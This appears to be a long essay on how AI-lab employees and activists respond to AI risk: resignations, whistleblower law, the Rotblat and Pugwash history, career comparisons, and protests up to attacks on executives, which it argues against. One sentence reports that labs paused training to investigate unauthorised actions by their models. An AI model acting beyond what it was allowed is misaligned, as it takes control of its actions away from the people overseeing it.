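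He therefore lost much less money than he had expected, but his decision is just as good a sign that he meant what he said, because he made it when he thought he would lose the money. The agreements did the most damage by making it hard to interpret other researchers' silence when they left, because the public couldn't tell whether they were content or had signed one.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a "right to warn" about AI. They asked companies to drop agreements that barred criticism over risks, let employees report dangers anonymously, and stop retaliating against people who spoke out. Center for Humane Technology's *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence, Safety* (2024) features one of the thirteen, who had left his job as a research engineer. Daniel Kokotajlo, another signatory, said several people still working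 at OpenAI signed anonymously because they feared retaliation, the NZ Herald reported.

Some of these protections are now law. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected certain employees of frontier model developers who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Developers cannot punish them for reporting or use contracts to stop them. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Employees need only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, and they can report it before any harm occurs. Large developers must also give them a way to report anonymously within the company.

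But these provisions cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They protect only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to deal with the problem. Benton would probably have qualified while at Anthropic, but Coxon probably would not, since he trained models. The law also doesn't protect posts on X. The EU's whistleblowing rules, which its AI Act extends to breaches of that act, can also protect someone who goes public after the authorities fail to respond, or when the danger is imminent or obvious. They don't help an employee whose company is taking a terrible risk without breaking any rule.

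Companies also have legitimate secrets, including the details of how to build dangerous models. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. Curi took the dismissals as a sign of how much dissent the company would tolerate. Both explanations could be true, and in either case colleagues who can't see the evidence may become more careful about what they say.

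### Thirteen hundred signatures

People who act together can share the burden, and they find out how many others agree. In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI wrote a letter supporting Anthropic, then under pressure from the Department of War. They argued that the government was trying to divide the companies, and that this would work only "if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece 2026). The same is true inside a company, where a hundred employees may each keep quiet because they think they are alone.

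That July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. They saw "a real risk" that this development would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, Thompson (2026) complained that most people who write such things "just go back to work" and build more powerful AI.

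The executives' names made the letter harder to ignore but also easier to sign. Publicly agreeing with one's boss takes little courage, so the 1,300 signatures were weaker evidence of each person's commitment than the thirteen in 2024. The signers also didn't commit to doing anything if the companies carried on as before.

A collective threat to resign worked at OpenAI in November 2023, when more than 700 of some 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board that had dismissed Sam Altman resigned and reinstated him. He returned within days. The employees had combined voice with the threat of exit, and none of them had to leave. But the board they opposed was supposed to oversee the company, so employees can use this tactic to defeat oversight as well as to support it. Several hundred researchers could use it to support oversight by pledging to stop work if their company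 broke a named safety commitment.

### What followed, and what only came later

By early September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models, and the July letter plausibly contributed to this. Nolan wrote that the companies acted "partly in response" to the growing concern that had produced the letter. But the incidents also gave them an obvious reason to pause, and outsiders cannot tell how much each factor mattered. The pause was also limited, since OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

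Coxon's resignation came too late to have caused those pauses, but Thompson reported that dozens of politicians called for new safety rules in the uproar that followed it. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described a surge of public interest in AI risk, and chief executives added to it by calling for a slowdown. The executives already held these views. A few hours before news of the resignation broke, Thompson had finished a passage saying that Amodei wanted a global pause and that Altman supported plans to slow down. The same day, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, had posted that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast.

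The evidence that steady pressure from inside works is less dramatic and perhaps better. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticised. Employees told Curi that they had also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to supporting it, including a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an auditing bill in California. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the progress of its own technology drove its positions. People close to the companies said that executives saw some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. The employees had an interest in claiming credit, but their objection to the group Brockman funded was specific and public, and his decision matched it.

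Anthropic's delay to its next large training run was known by late November, and Zarkesh did not attribute it to anyone's resignation. The effect of Bengio's appeal is even harder to assess, because a researcher who quit after reading it might have quit anyway.

Coxon didn't claim to know what would come of leaving. He described a four-step plan to *New York*: he didn't want to take part, so he would resign, then he would probably tell everyone, and he had no idea what the fourth step was.

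## Leaving to build institutions: Joseph Rotblat and Pugwash

At the end of 1944, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. More than twelve years later he helped start the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met privately to look for ways to prevent nuclear war. He and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. His resignation did nothing to stop the bomb, so his admirers usually point to the conferences, but historians still disagree about how much those achieved.

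### Why he joined and how he left

Rotblat was working in Liverpool in 1939 when he began to fear that a uranium bomb was possible. On a visit to Poland, he showed his calculations to his former supervisor, Ludwik Wertenstein, who found no errors in them. Rotblat recalled that Wertenstein would never have done such work himself but refused to advise him on the moral question. War broke out two days after Rotblat got back to Liverpool, and within weeks Germany had overrun Poland.

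In his essay *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), Rotblat explained that he came to accept the work by convincing himself that the only way to stop Germany from using an atomic bomb was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. He never meant anyone to use the bomb, even against the Germans, as a passage quoted in Miller's *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (2005) makes clear. He later came to think that the threat would not have deterred Hitler.

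By March 1944 Rotblat was at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's laboratory in New Mexico, living with James Chadwick, who led the British scientists there. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day in the war against Germany, and Rotblat felt that he was helping to betray an ally. He stayed unhappily for some months more in case the Germans found a shortcut. Late in the year he learned that they had abandoned their bomb project, which had been his reason for being at Los Alamos, and he asked to leave. The Germans had in practice given up as early as 1942, before he arrived.

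When Chadwick passed on the request, the laboratory's intelligence chief showed him a thick file of allegations that Rotblat planned to fly from England to Soviet-held Poland and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could easily disprove the dated conversations in the file, and the officer admitted that the file was worthless. But he insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving, and they agreed he would say instead that he was worried about his wife in Poland. A box with all his research notes and letters vanished on the train to New York, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

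Holdren's *Retrospective* calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. His colleagues didn't know why he had left, so his departure didn't prompt them to question their own work. In Hirschman's terms, it was exit without voice. The army tested the bomb seven months later and dropped two on Japan in August 1945, and there is no sign that his absence delayed either event. He could still say that he had stopped contributing once his reason for contributing had gone, and that mattered to his integrity, as it would have to George the chemist's.

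Rotblat asked other scientists why they had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, which they wanted to settle before joining any debate about using the bomb. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that all these scientists belonged to a minority with a social conscience, and that most of their colleagues were content to let somebody else decide what to do with their work.

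### The scientists who petitioned

Some of those who stayed tried to prevent the bombing. In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists under James Franck sent the Secretary of War a report, written mostly by Eugene Rabinowitch, asking the government not to use the bomb against civilians and to seek international control of nuclear energy. According to Rotblat's *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001), this was the first time scientists had expressed a collective opinion about the political and ethical consequences of the discovery.

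Leo Szilard, another member of the committee, followed it in July with a petition asking President Truman to give Japan the terms of surrender, and a chance to accept them, before using the bomb. Szilard had helped start the effort to build it in 1939, when he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that such a bomb was possible. The petition never reached Truman, and Groves responded by looking for evidence that Szilard had broken the law.

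So neither leaving nor petitioning changed the decision. The petitioners had little time and had to send their objections through the people they were objecting to. But they had found out who agreed with them, which Rotblat couldn't do because he had promised to stay silent. After Hiroshima, they and others formed groups that merged into the Federation of American Scientists, which still exists. Rabinowitch edited the movement's main journal, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, until he died in 1973.

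Rotblat's first attempt at an institution was less successful. In 1946 he helped set up a British counterpart, the Atomic Scientists Association, and organised the Atom Train, a travelling exhibition about nuclear energy. When Britain decided to make its own bomb, the association's better-connected vice-presidents blocked almost any statement against nuclear weapons. The association had little influence after that and dissolved in 1959.

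### From a manifesto to a conference

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. The explosion was much larger than expected, and radioactive fallout made the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill and killed one. Rotblat worked out from the fallout that the bomb had a third stage that made it far dirtier than the American authorities had admitted. He told the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who decided to ask eminent scientists to sign a public warning. Einstein agreed to sign. Russell was on a flight to Paris when the pilot announced that Einstein had died, but a letter with Einstein's signature was waiting at the hotel.

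Eleven people signed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, which Russell read to a packed press conference in London on 9 July 1955. He asked Rotblat to chair it because Rotblat was the only signatory who had worked on the Manhattan Project and could answer technical questions about the bomb. Rotblat's authority on the physics came from having joined the project, not from leaving it.

The signatories called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, offered to pay for a meeting at Pugwash, the village in Nova Scotia where he was born. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries, including the Soviet Union and China, met there in July 1957. Rotblat thought the meeting would probably end in disagreement, but the participants voted unanimously to set up a permanent organisation, and he ran it until 1973. Rabinowitch and Szilard, who had not resigned,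 were also at the first meeting, so scientists did not have to resign to help build the institution.

Participants came as individuals, not as delegates, and journalists were absent, especially from the smaller meetings, so people could say things that official negotiators couldn't. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes how governments that had distrusted the meetings came to value them as an unofficial channel. Both sides also tried to use them. In 1960 the Soviet government invited Pugwash to send delegates to a disarmament congress in Moscow. Alexander Topchiev, the leader of the Soviet group, presented the invitation. Rotblat persuaded the committee to refuse because the congress was obvious propaganda. Topchiev then took Rotblat aside and thanked him warmly, because he knew that Pugwash would be useless to both sides if the West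 stopped trusting it.

### How much did Pugwash achieve?

British Pugwash (2025) says the conferences laid the foundations for several agreements, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet group after Topchiev, made similar claims in 1972, in a list that included six treaties (Evangelista, 2023, *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*). But he drew up the list to persuade his government to keep supporting the group (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019, *Article Review Forum No. 852*), so he had a strong incentive to overstate what the conferences had achieved.

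The evidence of Pugwash's influence on the test ban is mixed. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed putting sealed "black boxes" of instruments in each other's countries to detect underground explosions, as a way round the Soviet objection to inspectors. Pierce Corden recounts that talks on an underground ban failed. The 1963 treaty banned tests everywhere except underground, so it didn't need the boxes. The proposal may still have helped by keeping the two sides talking. Other go-betweens also have a claim to credit. Allen Pietrobon (2016) has shown that Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, twice carried messages from President Kennedy to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, when the negotiations had stalled. Von Hippel (2025), in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, argued that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public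 is engaged, as it was after Bikini.

The missile treaty is the stronger case, and Matthew Evangelista makes it in most detail in *Unarmed Forces*. Anti-ballistic missiles shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, and American scientists saw two dangers in them. A country facing such defences could respond most cheaply by building more warheads, and in a crisis each side would be tempted to strike first, because its defences would then face only a weakened reply. Soviet scientists were sceptical when they first heard this argument at Pugwash. The head of their delegation was still sceptical in January 1964 but accepted it later that year, after informal meetings with Americans he knew through the conferences.

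Several of these scientists, or their superiors, could speak directly to the Soviet leadership. Officials followed the discussions closely, and a KGB agent who attended may have reported to the leadership. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences to two sites each.

*The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2022), an evaluation on the EA Forum, tested Evangelista's account step by step. It found strong evidence that Pugwash changed Soviet scientists' minds, but only weak evidence that the scientists then persuaded their government. The Soviet leaders may simply have concluded that missile defence wouldn't work, in which case they gave up nothing by limiting it. The evaluator thought this about as likely as Evangelista's view that the leaders still had hopes for the technology and needed the scientists to talk them out of it. One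 reader asked how an even chance could support the evaluation's conclusion that such dialogues can have "very large effects". It can in expected value, because half the value of a treaty is still a lot for a series of conferences to achieve. But the evaluator also doubted that the treaty had slowed the arms race much, since the Soviet stockpile kept growing, and thought its main benefit was making later agreements easier.

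During the Cold War, American opponents called Pugwash a Communist front, a charge that fits badly with the episode of the Moscow congress. Others think its influence was negligible and give Ronald Reagan's administration sole credit for ending the Cold War. That view is hard to settle, because many of the records are still classified and private conversations with ministers leave no trace.

Another difficulty is that people study Pugwash because it seems to have worked. A historian of arms control raised this with the evaluator, who replied that the aim was to see the most a dialogue can achieve. That is a fair aim, but someone thinking of starting a conference also needs to know how many similar conferences achieved nothing.

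Pugwash was cheap to run. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, noted that its American group wanted $50,000 for 1963 (roughly $500,000 today) and got by on about half that in most years. In October 1965 it expected to be $9,000 short. A donor who covered the gap would have made an obvious difference, though Karnofsky doubted that such bargains are as easy to find now that philanthropists have far more money. Donors could also do damage. Eaton's friendship with Khrushchev and his love of publicity embarrassed the scientists so much that they gave up his support and then struggled to replace it.

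### Saunders and the Manhattan Project

Engineers at AI companies often compare themselves with the physicists at Los Alamos. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders wrote that during his three years at OpenAI he sometimes imagined being a nuclear physicist in the 1940s. He thought he might well have joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler. He hoped he would then have resigned like Rotblat or signed Szilard's petition, but feared he would have done neither and watched the news from Hiroshima in horror.

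From this he drew rules for anyone who builds a dangerous technology to get there before somebody worse. They should write down in advance what would make them stop, keep checking how close the rival really is, and seriously try alternatives such as negotiation. They should not hand power to people nobody can hold to account. If they can't keep to these rules, the safest default is to leave. Saunders left OpenAI in 2024, after his proposals to its leaders led nowhere.

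The comparison is most useful on the question of when to stop. Rotblat had joined for one reason and could recognise when it no longer held, whereas Carlsmith never said what would make him leave Anthropic. But Rotblat's reason depended on a single rival, Germany, which gave up. An AI company has several rivals, and an employee who waits for them to give up may wait for ever. Saunders conceded that the race between the Western companies is fairly close, and that an AI company can't realistically send everybody home. He suggested that it could instead stop making its models more capable and work on making them reliable.

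The physicists also understood the bomb better than AI researchers understand their systems. Before the first test, they calculated whether it might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Saunders wrote that they had ruled this out beyond reasonable doubt, but a reader corrected him, since Enrico Fermi and others kept checking until the day of the test. Still, they had equations to check, and Saunders thought anything as good was unlikely to exist for AI. The danger also lay in what governments would do with the bomb, and no one at Los Alamos feared that it would pursue aims of its own. Rotblat's story is therefore a better guide to the misuse of AI than to the loss of control over it.

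The two cases also differ in secrecy. Rotblat could not tell even his friends why he was leaving, while Saunders was free to publish his reasons and did, so AI researchers have less of an excuse for staying silent. Saunders asked other engineers to consider helping governments and civil society understand AI, as he planned to do himself, because if all the talent went to the companies, nobody outside them would be able to judge what they were doing.

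### The institutional critique

His advice touches on an old complaint that effective altruism tells people how to do good individually and neglects the institutions that cause the harm. Amia Srinivasan made the complaint in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), a review of a book by William MacAskill. She argued that effective altruists calculate what one more person can add while assuming that everybody else will carry on as before. This is easy to do for an individual with a salary, but not for a class or a political movement. She asked how anyone would calculate the expected value of becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary, since this would mean putting a number on a society that nobody can yet picture.

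Iason Gabriel argued in *Effective Altruism and Its Critics* (2017) that people who insist on good measurements will tend to choose mosquito nets over a political campaign, even where the campaign would do more. Researchers can test nets in a randomised trial by giving them to some villages and not to others, but nobody can run such a trial of land reform or a constitution.

Brian Berkey replied in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (2018) that nothing in the movement's basic reasoning excludes politics. If campaigning for a law does more good than buying mosquito nets, effective altruists should campaign. Critics who accept this disagree with effective altruists only about the facts, and may be right about them. Otherwise, they must argue that people should support institutional reform even when they could help the victims more in some other way, which would be hard to justify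 to the victims.

Berkey rebuts the claim that effective altruists are committed to leaving institutions alone, but doesn't show that they judge institutions well, which was Gabriel's main worry. That worry applies less to AI risk than to global health, because anyone who gives to AI risk research has already accepted that its benefits are nearly impossible to measure. They have no good reason to avoid politics because its benefits are also hard to measure.

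### What people ought to do together

Srinivasan's point about the individual is harder to answer, and Alexander Dietz stated it more precisely in *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations* (2019). What we ought to do together may differ from what each of us ought to do given how the others will behave.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a hundred engineers each have a year to spare. An engineer who spends it earning and donating saves one life. If at least sixty of them campaign for a safety law instead, the law passes and saves 1,000 lives, but if fewer campaign, it fails. At present all of them donate, saving a hundred lives in total. Anyone who switched to campaigning alone would save nobody, so each is right to keep donating. Yet the group is doing badly, because sixty campaigners and forty donors would save 1,040 lives. Someone using a theory that considers only one person's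 choices would miss this failure.

Parfit had noticed the same problem, and his example of the miners shows why dividing up the credit wouldn't solve it. An effective altruist can partly solve it by counting the chance of making the difference. An engineer who thinks there is more than one chance in 1,000 that exactly fifty-nine others will join should join too, since the expected gain from 1,000 lives at those odds is more than the one life she gives up. But if she is quite sure that nobody else will join, then by this calculation she should stick to her donations, and so should the other ninety-nine if they are equally sure.

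She can do better by changing what the others expect. She might ask them to sign a promise to campaign if fifty-nine others sign. Signing carries almost no risk if too few people do it, and once there are sixty signatures nobody has to act alone. Much institutional work is like this. Before 1957, American physicists had almost no way to discuss missile defence with Soviet colleagues. Pugwash gave them one, and the arguments they later took to their governments depended on it.

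None of this proves that a person should always prefer the joint project. Sometimes the others won't join, and she could have saved somebody during the year she spent waiting for them.

### Choosing between a gift, a laboratory and a ministry

An engineer who fears AI might have three options. She could keep her job and donate to an outside evaluator such as METR, which Benton joined when he left Anthropic. She could also take a research post at a non-profit or join a government agency that is drafting rules for testing AI models.

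To compare them she needs to estimate how large the effect would be in each year if things went well, the chance that she makes the difference, and how long the effect would last. She also has to allow for the chance that the work does harm, and for how soon somebody would notice and put it right. A simple formula for the expected effect is

size × chance she matters × [(1 − *h*) × years it lasts − *h* × years until someone corrects it]

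where *h* is the chance that the work turns out to be harmful, to the same degree as it might have helped. The figures below are again invented, and the sizes are in arbitrary units.

| | Donation | Research post | Government job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the effect per year | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Chance that she makes the difference | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Years it lasts | 3 | 2 | 10 |
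| Chance that it does harm (*h*) | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Years until someone corrects it | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Expected effect | 2.2 | 3.4 | 6.4 |

A rule that binds every company can do far more than one laboratory's result, but many people help write it, so her own part is less likely to matter. In this example the two effects cancel out, so the government job is no better than the donation in any single year, but it is better overall because the rule lasts longer.

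That makes the agency job vulnerable, because if the next government repeals good rules after three years, the job's score falls from 6.4 to 1.5, the worst of the three. The score falls just as far if she expects the danger from AI to be settled within three years, since anything the rule does after that comes too late. Someone who expects the danger that soon should take the research post, while a colleague who disagrees with her only about the date should go to the agency. The agency job beats the research post only if a good rule lasts, and matters, for about six years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. But restraint can weaken even while treaties remain in force. In April, Pugwash (2026) warned that a return to nuclear testing was threatening the credibility of the 1996 ban on all such tests.

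Mistakes are easiest to correct in research, where other people can repeat an experiment. A donor can stop giving next month if the evaluator disappoints her. The largest foundations are harder to correct, because their errors can shape a whole field and nobody outside can overrule them. The British Academy's *Philanthropy and global disorder* suggests that they may have to become more accountable for how they decide what to fund. Courts, legislators and voters can all correct a bad rule, but slowly. If the correction took ten years instead of two, the government job would score 4.0, only a little above the research post.

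The table has no row for difficulty of measurement, because being hard to measure doesn't make an effect smaller. It should make her trust a figure less, though, and by Karnofsky's argument the roughest estimate, here the 1 in 1,000 chance, needs the largest correction. If the chance were 1 in 2,000, the government job would score 3.2 and the research post would score higher, and nobody can tell those two chances apart just by thinking about them.

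She can find out some of what she needs by asking. The agency can tell her how many people are working on the rule and whether it has another candidate for the post. A lawyer can tell her whether the rule would rest on a statute or on an order that the next minister could easily cancel.

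## Hunger strikes, blockades and attacks on AI companies

People without research skills or much money to give can still protest. On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Reichstadter, 45, had left his two teenage children in Miami to campaign against AI.

### The hunger strikes

Reichstadter gave a security guard a letter asking Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025), he demanded that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI and use its resources to end the global race through international negotiations. He also demanded that Amodei explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives.

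Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a fast outside Google DeepMind's London office a few days later. Denys Sheremet travelled from Amsterdam to join him on the third day, as Dazed (2025) reported. Trazzi asked DeepMind to halt development if other companies did the same. Like the engineers' promise to campaign if fifty-nine others sign, such a commitment would require nothing of a company until its rivals agreed. Trazzi fainted after about a week and stopped on the advice of two doctors, while Sheremet carried on. Reichstadter's strike lasted 30 days, according to KALW (2025).

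Neither company did what the strikers asked, and Anthropic had made no public response after two weeks. Trazzi still thinks the strike was worthwhile. In *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, a post introducing his documentary about it, he pointed to coverage in The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News, and to support from DeepMind employees. By September 2026 Amodei was saying he wanted a global pause, but nothing connects his view to the fasts.

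A reader of the forum post *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* had argued that a hunger strike can work by coercing its target or by attracting attention. The reader ruled out coercion and expected attention only from people who already agreed. The press coverage suggests that the reader was too pessimistic about attention, but the point about coercion is stronger. When imprisoned suffragettes refused food from 1909 onwards, the British government had to let them die, force-feed them or release them. Anthropic faced no such choice, because Reichstadter was free to go home and eat. His fast showed passers-by that he was sincere, which is some reason to listen to him but very little evidence that he is right.

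### Chaining the doors

Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, a former electrical engineering technician, had both been involved in PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023. According to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, they wanted to break the law in protest, but PauseAI permits only lawful action. "I kicked them out," said Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American sister organisation. In 2024 the two men founded Stop AI, which demands a permanent global ban on artificial superintelligence.

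Stop AI blocked OpenAI's doors several times between October 2024 and February 2025. On 22 February its members chained and locked the front doors of the company's headquarters and sat down in front of them. Kirchner announced through a bullhorn what they were doing and invited others to join. It was a Saturday and the offices were closed, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. Police said the protesters could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, but they refused.

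Three of them faced misdemeanour charges and readily admitted blocking the doors. They wanted a trial so that they could put the danger from AI before a jury. A member of their defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science for more than 40 years, was the first to stand trial. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business* records that a jury convicted her in 2026 of trespassing, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse.

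The judge then dismissed the business count against Kaufmyn because of free-speech concerns, her lawyer told Gazetteer SF (*Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*). She received 14 days in jail, of which she expected to serve seven, and an order to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. The AI researcher Stuart Russell had testified for the defence. Kaufmyn said the verdict made her "disappointed in humans", but the jurors were deciding whether she had broken particular laws, so their verdict is weak evidence of what they thought about extinction.

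Police arrested Reichstadter again in December 2025 for allegedly defying a court order to keep away from OpenAI.

### Threats and attacks

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to shelter in place. Callers had told police that Kirchner was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people", according to Goldman. Stop AI said he had assaulted one of its members and that it feared he might get a weapon. The threats and the assault remain allegations. Kirchner announced that he was no longer part of the group. He missed a court hearing over the blockades that day, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest. He was still missing the following April.

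Early on 10 April 2026 somebody threw an incendiary device at Altman's home and set a gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of throwing it in an attempt to kill Altman, and then going to OpenAI's headquarters and threatening to burn it down with the people inside. They say he was carrying a document that called for killing AI executives and referred to "our impending extinction".

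Moreno-Gama faces two federal charges, set out in the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). He also faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, according to Courthouse News. He has pleaded not guilty. His public defender called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She later said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's July report, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). That month, the court set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

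Some violence connected with AI has nothing to do with fear of extinction. Days before the attack on Altman's home, somebody fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre. Gibson said he found a note reading "No data centers". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) also reports that Princeton researchers counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI or data centres. Residents near such sites mostly complain about electricity bills and noise. *Beyond Misuse*, an analysis from West Point, follows the scholar Mauro Lubrano in distinguishing material grievances like these from grievances about the loss of meaning and human identity, and from the fear that technology threatens humanity itself.

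### How the protest groups responded

PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack on Altman's home and said that Moreno-Gama had never been a member, though he had used both groups' public forums. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he posted 34 messages in two years, none of which explicitly called for violence. Moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. They banned him after the attack, and one moderator began deleting his posts, as is usual after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them. Stop AI said he asked on its forum, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?", got a firm yes, and stopped posting.

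Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, told "the doomers" to look at what they had helped incite. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of both groups, said that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Lubrano thought it was wrong to blame such groups for an attack just because they exist. He recalled that the Luddites, the English textile workers who opposed machinery, turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns.

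PauseAI argued that without peaceful movements, isolated and desperate people would have nobody urging restraint. That is plausible, but an open forum may not provide much restraint. A firm ban on discussing violence protects the other members and the group's reputation, but it also ends discussion with the person who most needs it. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, called for an "active, ongoing effort" to prevent radicalisation. That effort would have to include somebody willing to talk with that person.

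If the danger is real, people can't be expected to keep quiet about it just because a listener might react badly. Altman and other executives have given similar warnings. But people who warn of the danger can also say plainly which actions would not help.

### Rawls's test

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), defined civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or a government policy. The protesters appeal to the majority's sense of justice, and they show their respect for law in general by acting openly and accepting the penalty. Rawls thought that this could be justified in a nearly just democracy on three conditions:

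1. The protesters are opposing a substantial and clear injustice.
2. They have already appealed to the majority by lawful means, in good faith, and failed.
3. If every group with an equally good case did the same, the resulting disorder would not undermine respect for the law.

He added that protesters should consider whether the act is likely to serve their aims.

A hunger strike on a public pavement can be legal, so it usually doesn't require this justification. The only difficulty is that Reichstadter said he would continue until Amodei met him, and a threat to starve puts pressure on a person's conscience without giving them a reason to change their mind.

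The February blockade fits Rawls's definition well. The protesters announced it, hurt nobody and stayed for the police, and Kaufmyn has begun serving her sentence, according to the Human Rights Research Center's *AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash Over AI*. Kirchner's failure to appear in court does not fit the definition.

It is harder to say whether the blockade was justified. Rawls wanted the injustice to be clear enough for most citizens to recognise, as when a minority is denied the vote, but it isn't clear that AI will kill everyone. Stop AI has a better case if it relies on Häggström's complaint that the companies are imposing a risk nobody has agreed to. People can see this because the companies' chief executives acknowledge the risk.

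The second condition is a bigger problem. PauseAI was only 17 months old when the blockades began. California's governor had just vetoed a bill to regulate the most powerful models, but he signed another, SB 53, a year later. Rawls allowed protesters to skip lawful appeals in extreme cases, and Kaufmyn believed there was a credible risk of extinction "within the next one to three years". Unless she was right about the date, she gave up on legislators too early. She now plans to lobby San Francisco's supervisors, who she said are "the ones that need to stop those companies".

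The third condition is easier to meet, because a dozen people outside a closed office do little damage to public order, though the damage would be much greater if every aggrieved group in a city chained doors.

The attack on Altman's home doesn't meet Rawls's definition of civil disobedience, because it was violent and whoever threw the device ran away. A threat to murder staff doesn't meet it either. But Rawls granted that militant resistance is sometimes justified and chose not to discuss when, so an act can fall outside his definition and still be right, and the case against violence needs a separate argument.

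### Why extinction seems to license violence

Kaufmyn asked people to imagine believing what she did about extinction: "what would you do?" Her own answer was to sit down in front of a door, but her belief seems to permit far more. Most people think it is right to use force, even lethal force, to stop a murderer if nothing else will work. If AI executives are about to cause eight billion deaths, the same principle seems to cover attacks on them. An expected-value calculation also seems to support such attacks, because one with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction would save 8,000 lives in expectation.

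One condition of the right to defend others, however, is good evidence of the threat, such as seeing a gunman take aim. People who expect AI to cause extinction are relying on a long argument about machines that nobody has built yet, and well-informed people disagree about nearly every step.

Force must also be able to stop the threat. Jeff McMahan argued in *Killing in War* (2009) that even a person responsible for a threat is not liable to be killed if killing them would do nothing to avert it. Stopping a gunman can prevent a shooting, but an attack on one AI executive would leave thousands of researchers, several rival companies and all the published methods in place. The company would appoint a successor, who would probably have heavier security and be less willing to listen to critics.

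The estimate of one chance in a million also leaves out the harm an attack could do to the cause. In 2026 politicians and many employees of AI companies were already asking for restraint. If an attack also has two chances in a million of wrecking an agreement that would have prevented extinction, the expected result is a net loss of 8,000 lives, in addition to the attack's victims. Both probabilities are invented and nobody could measure either, so huge stakes make an attack look justified only to someone who has already assumed that it helps.

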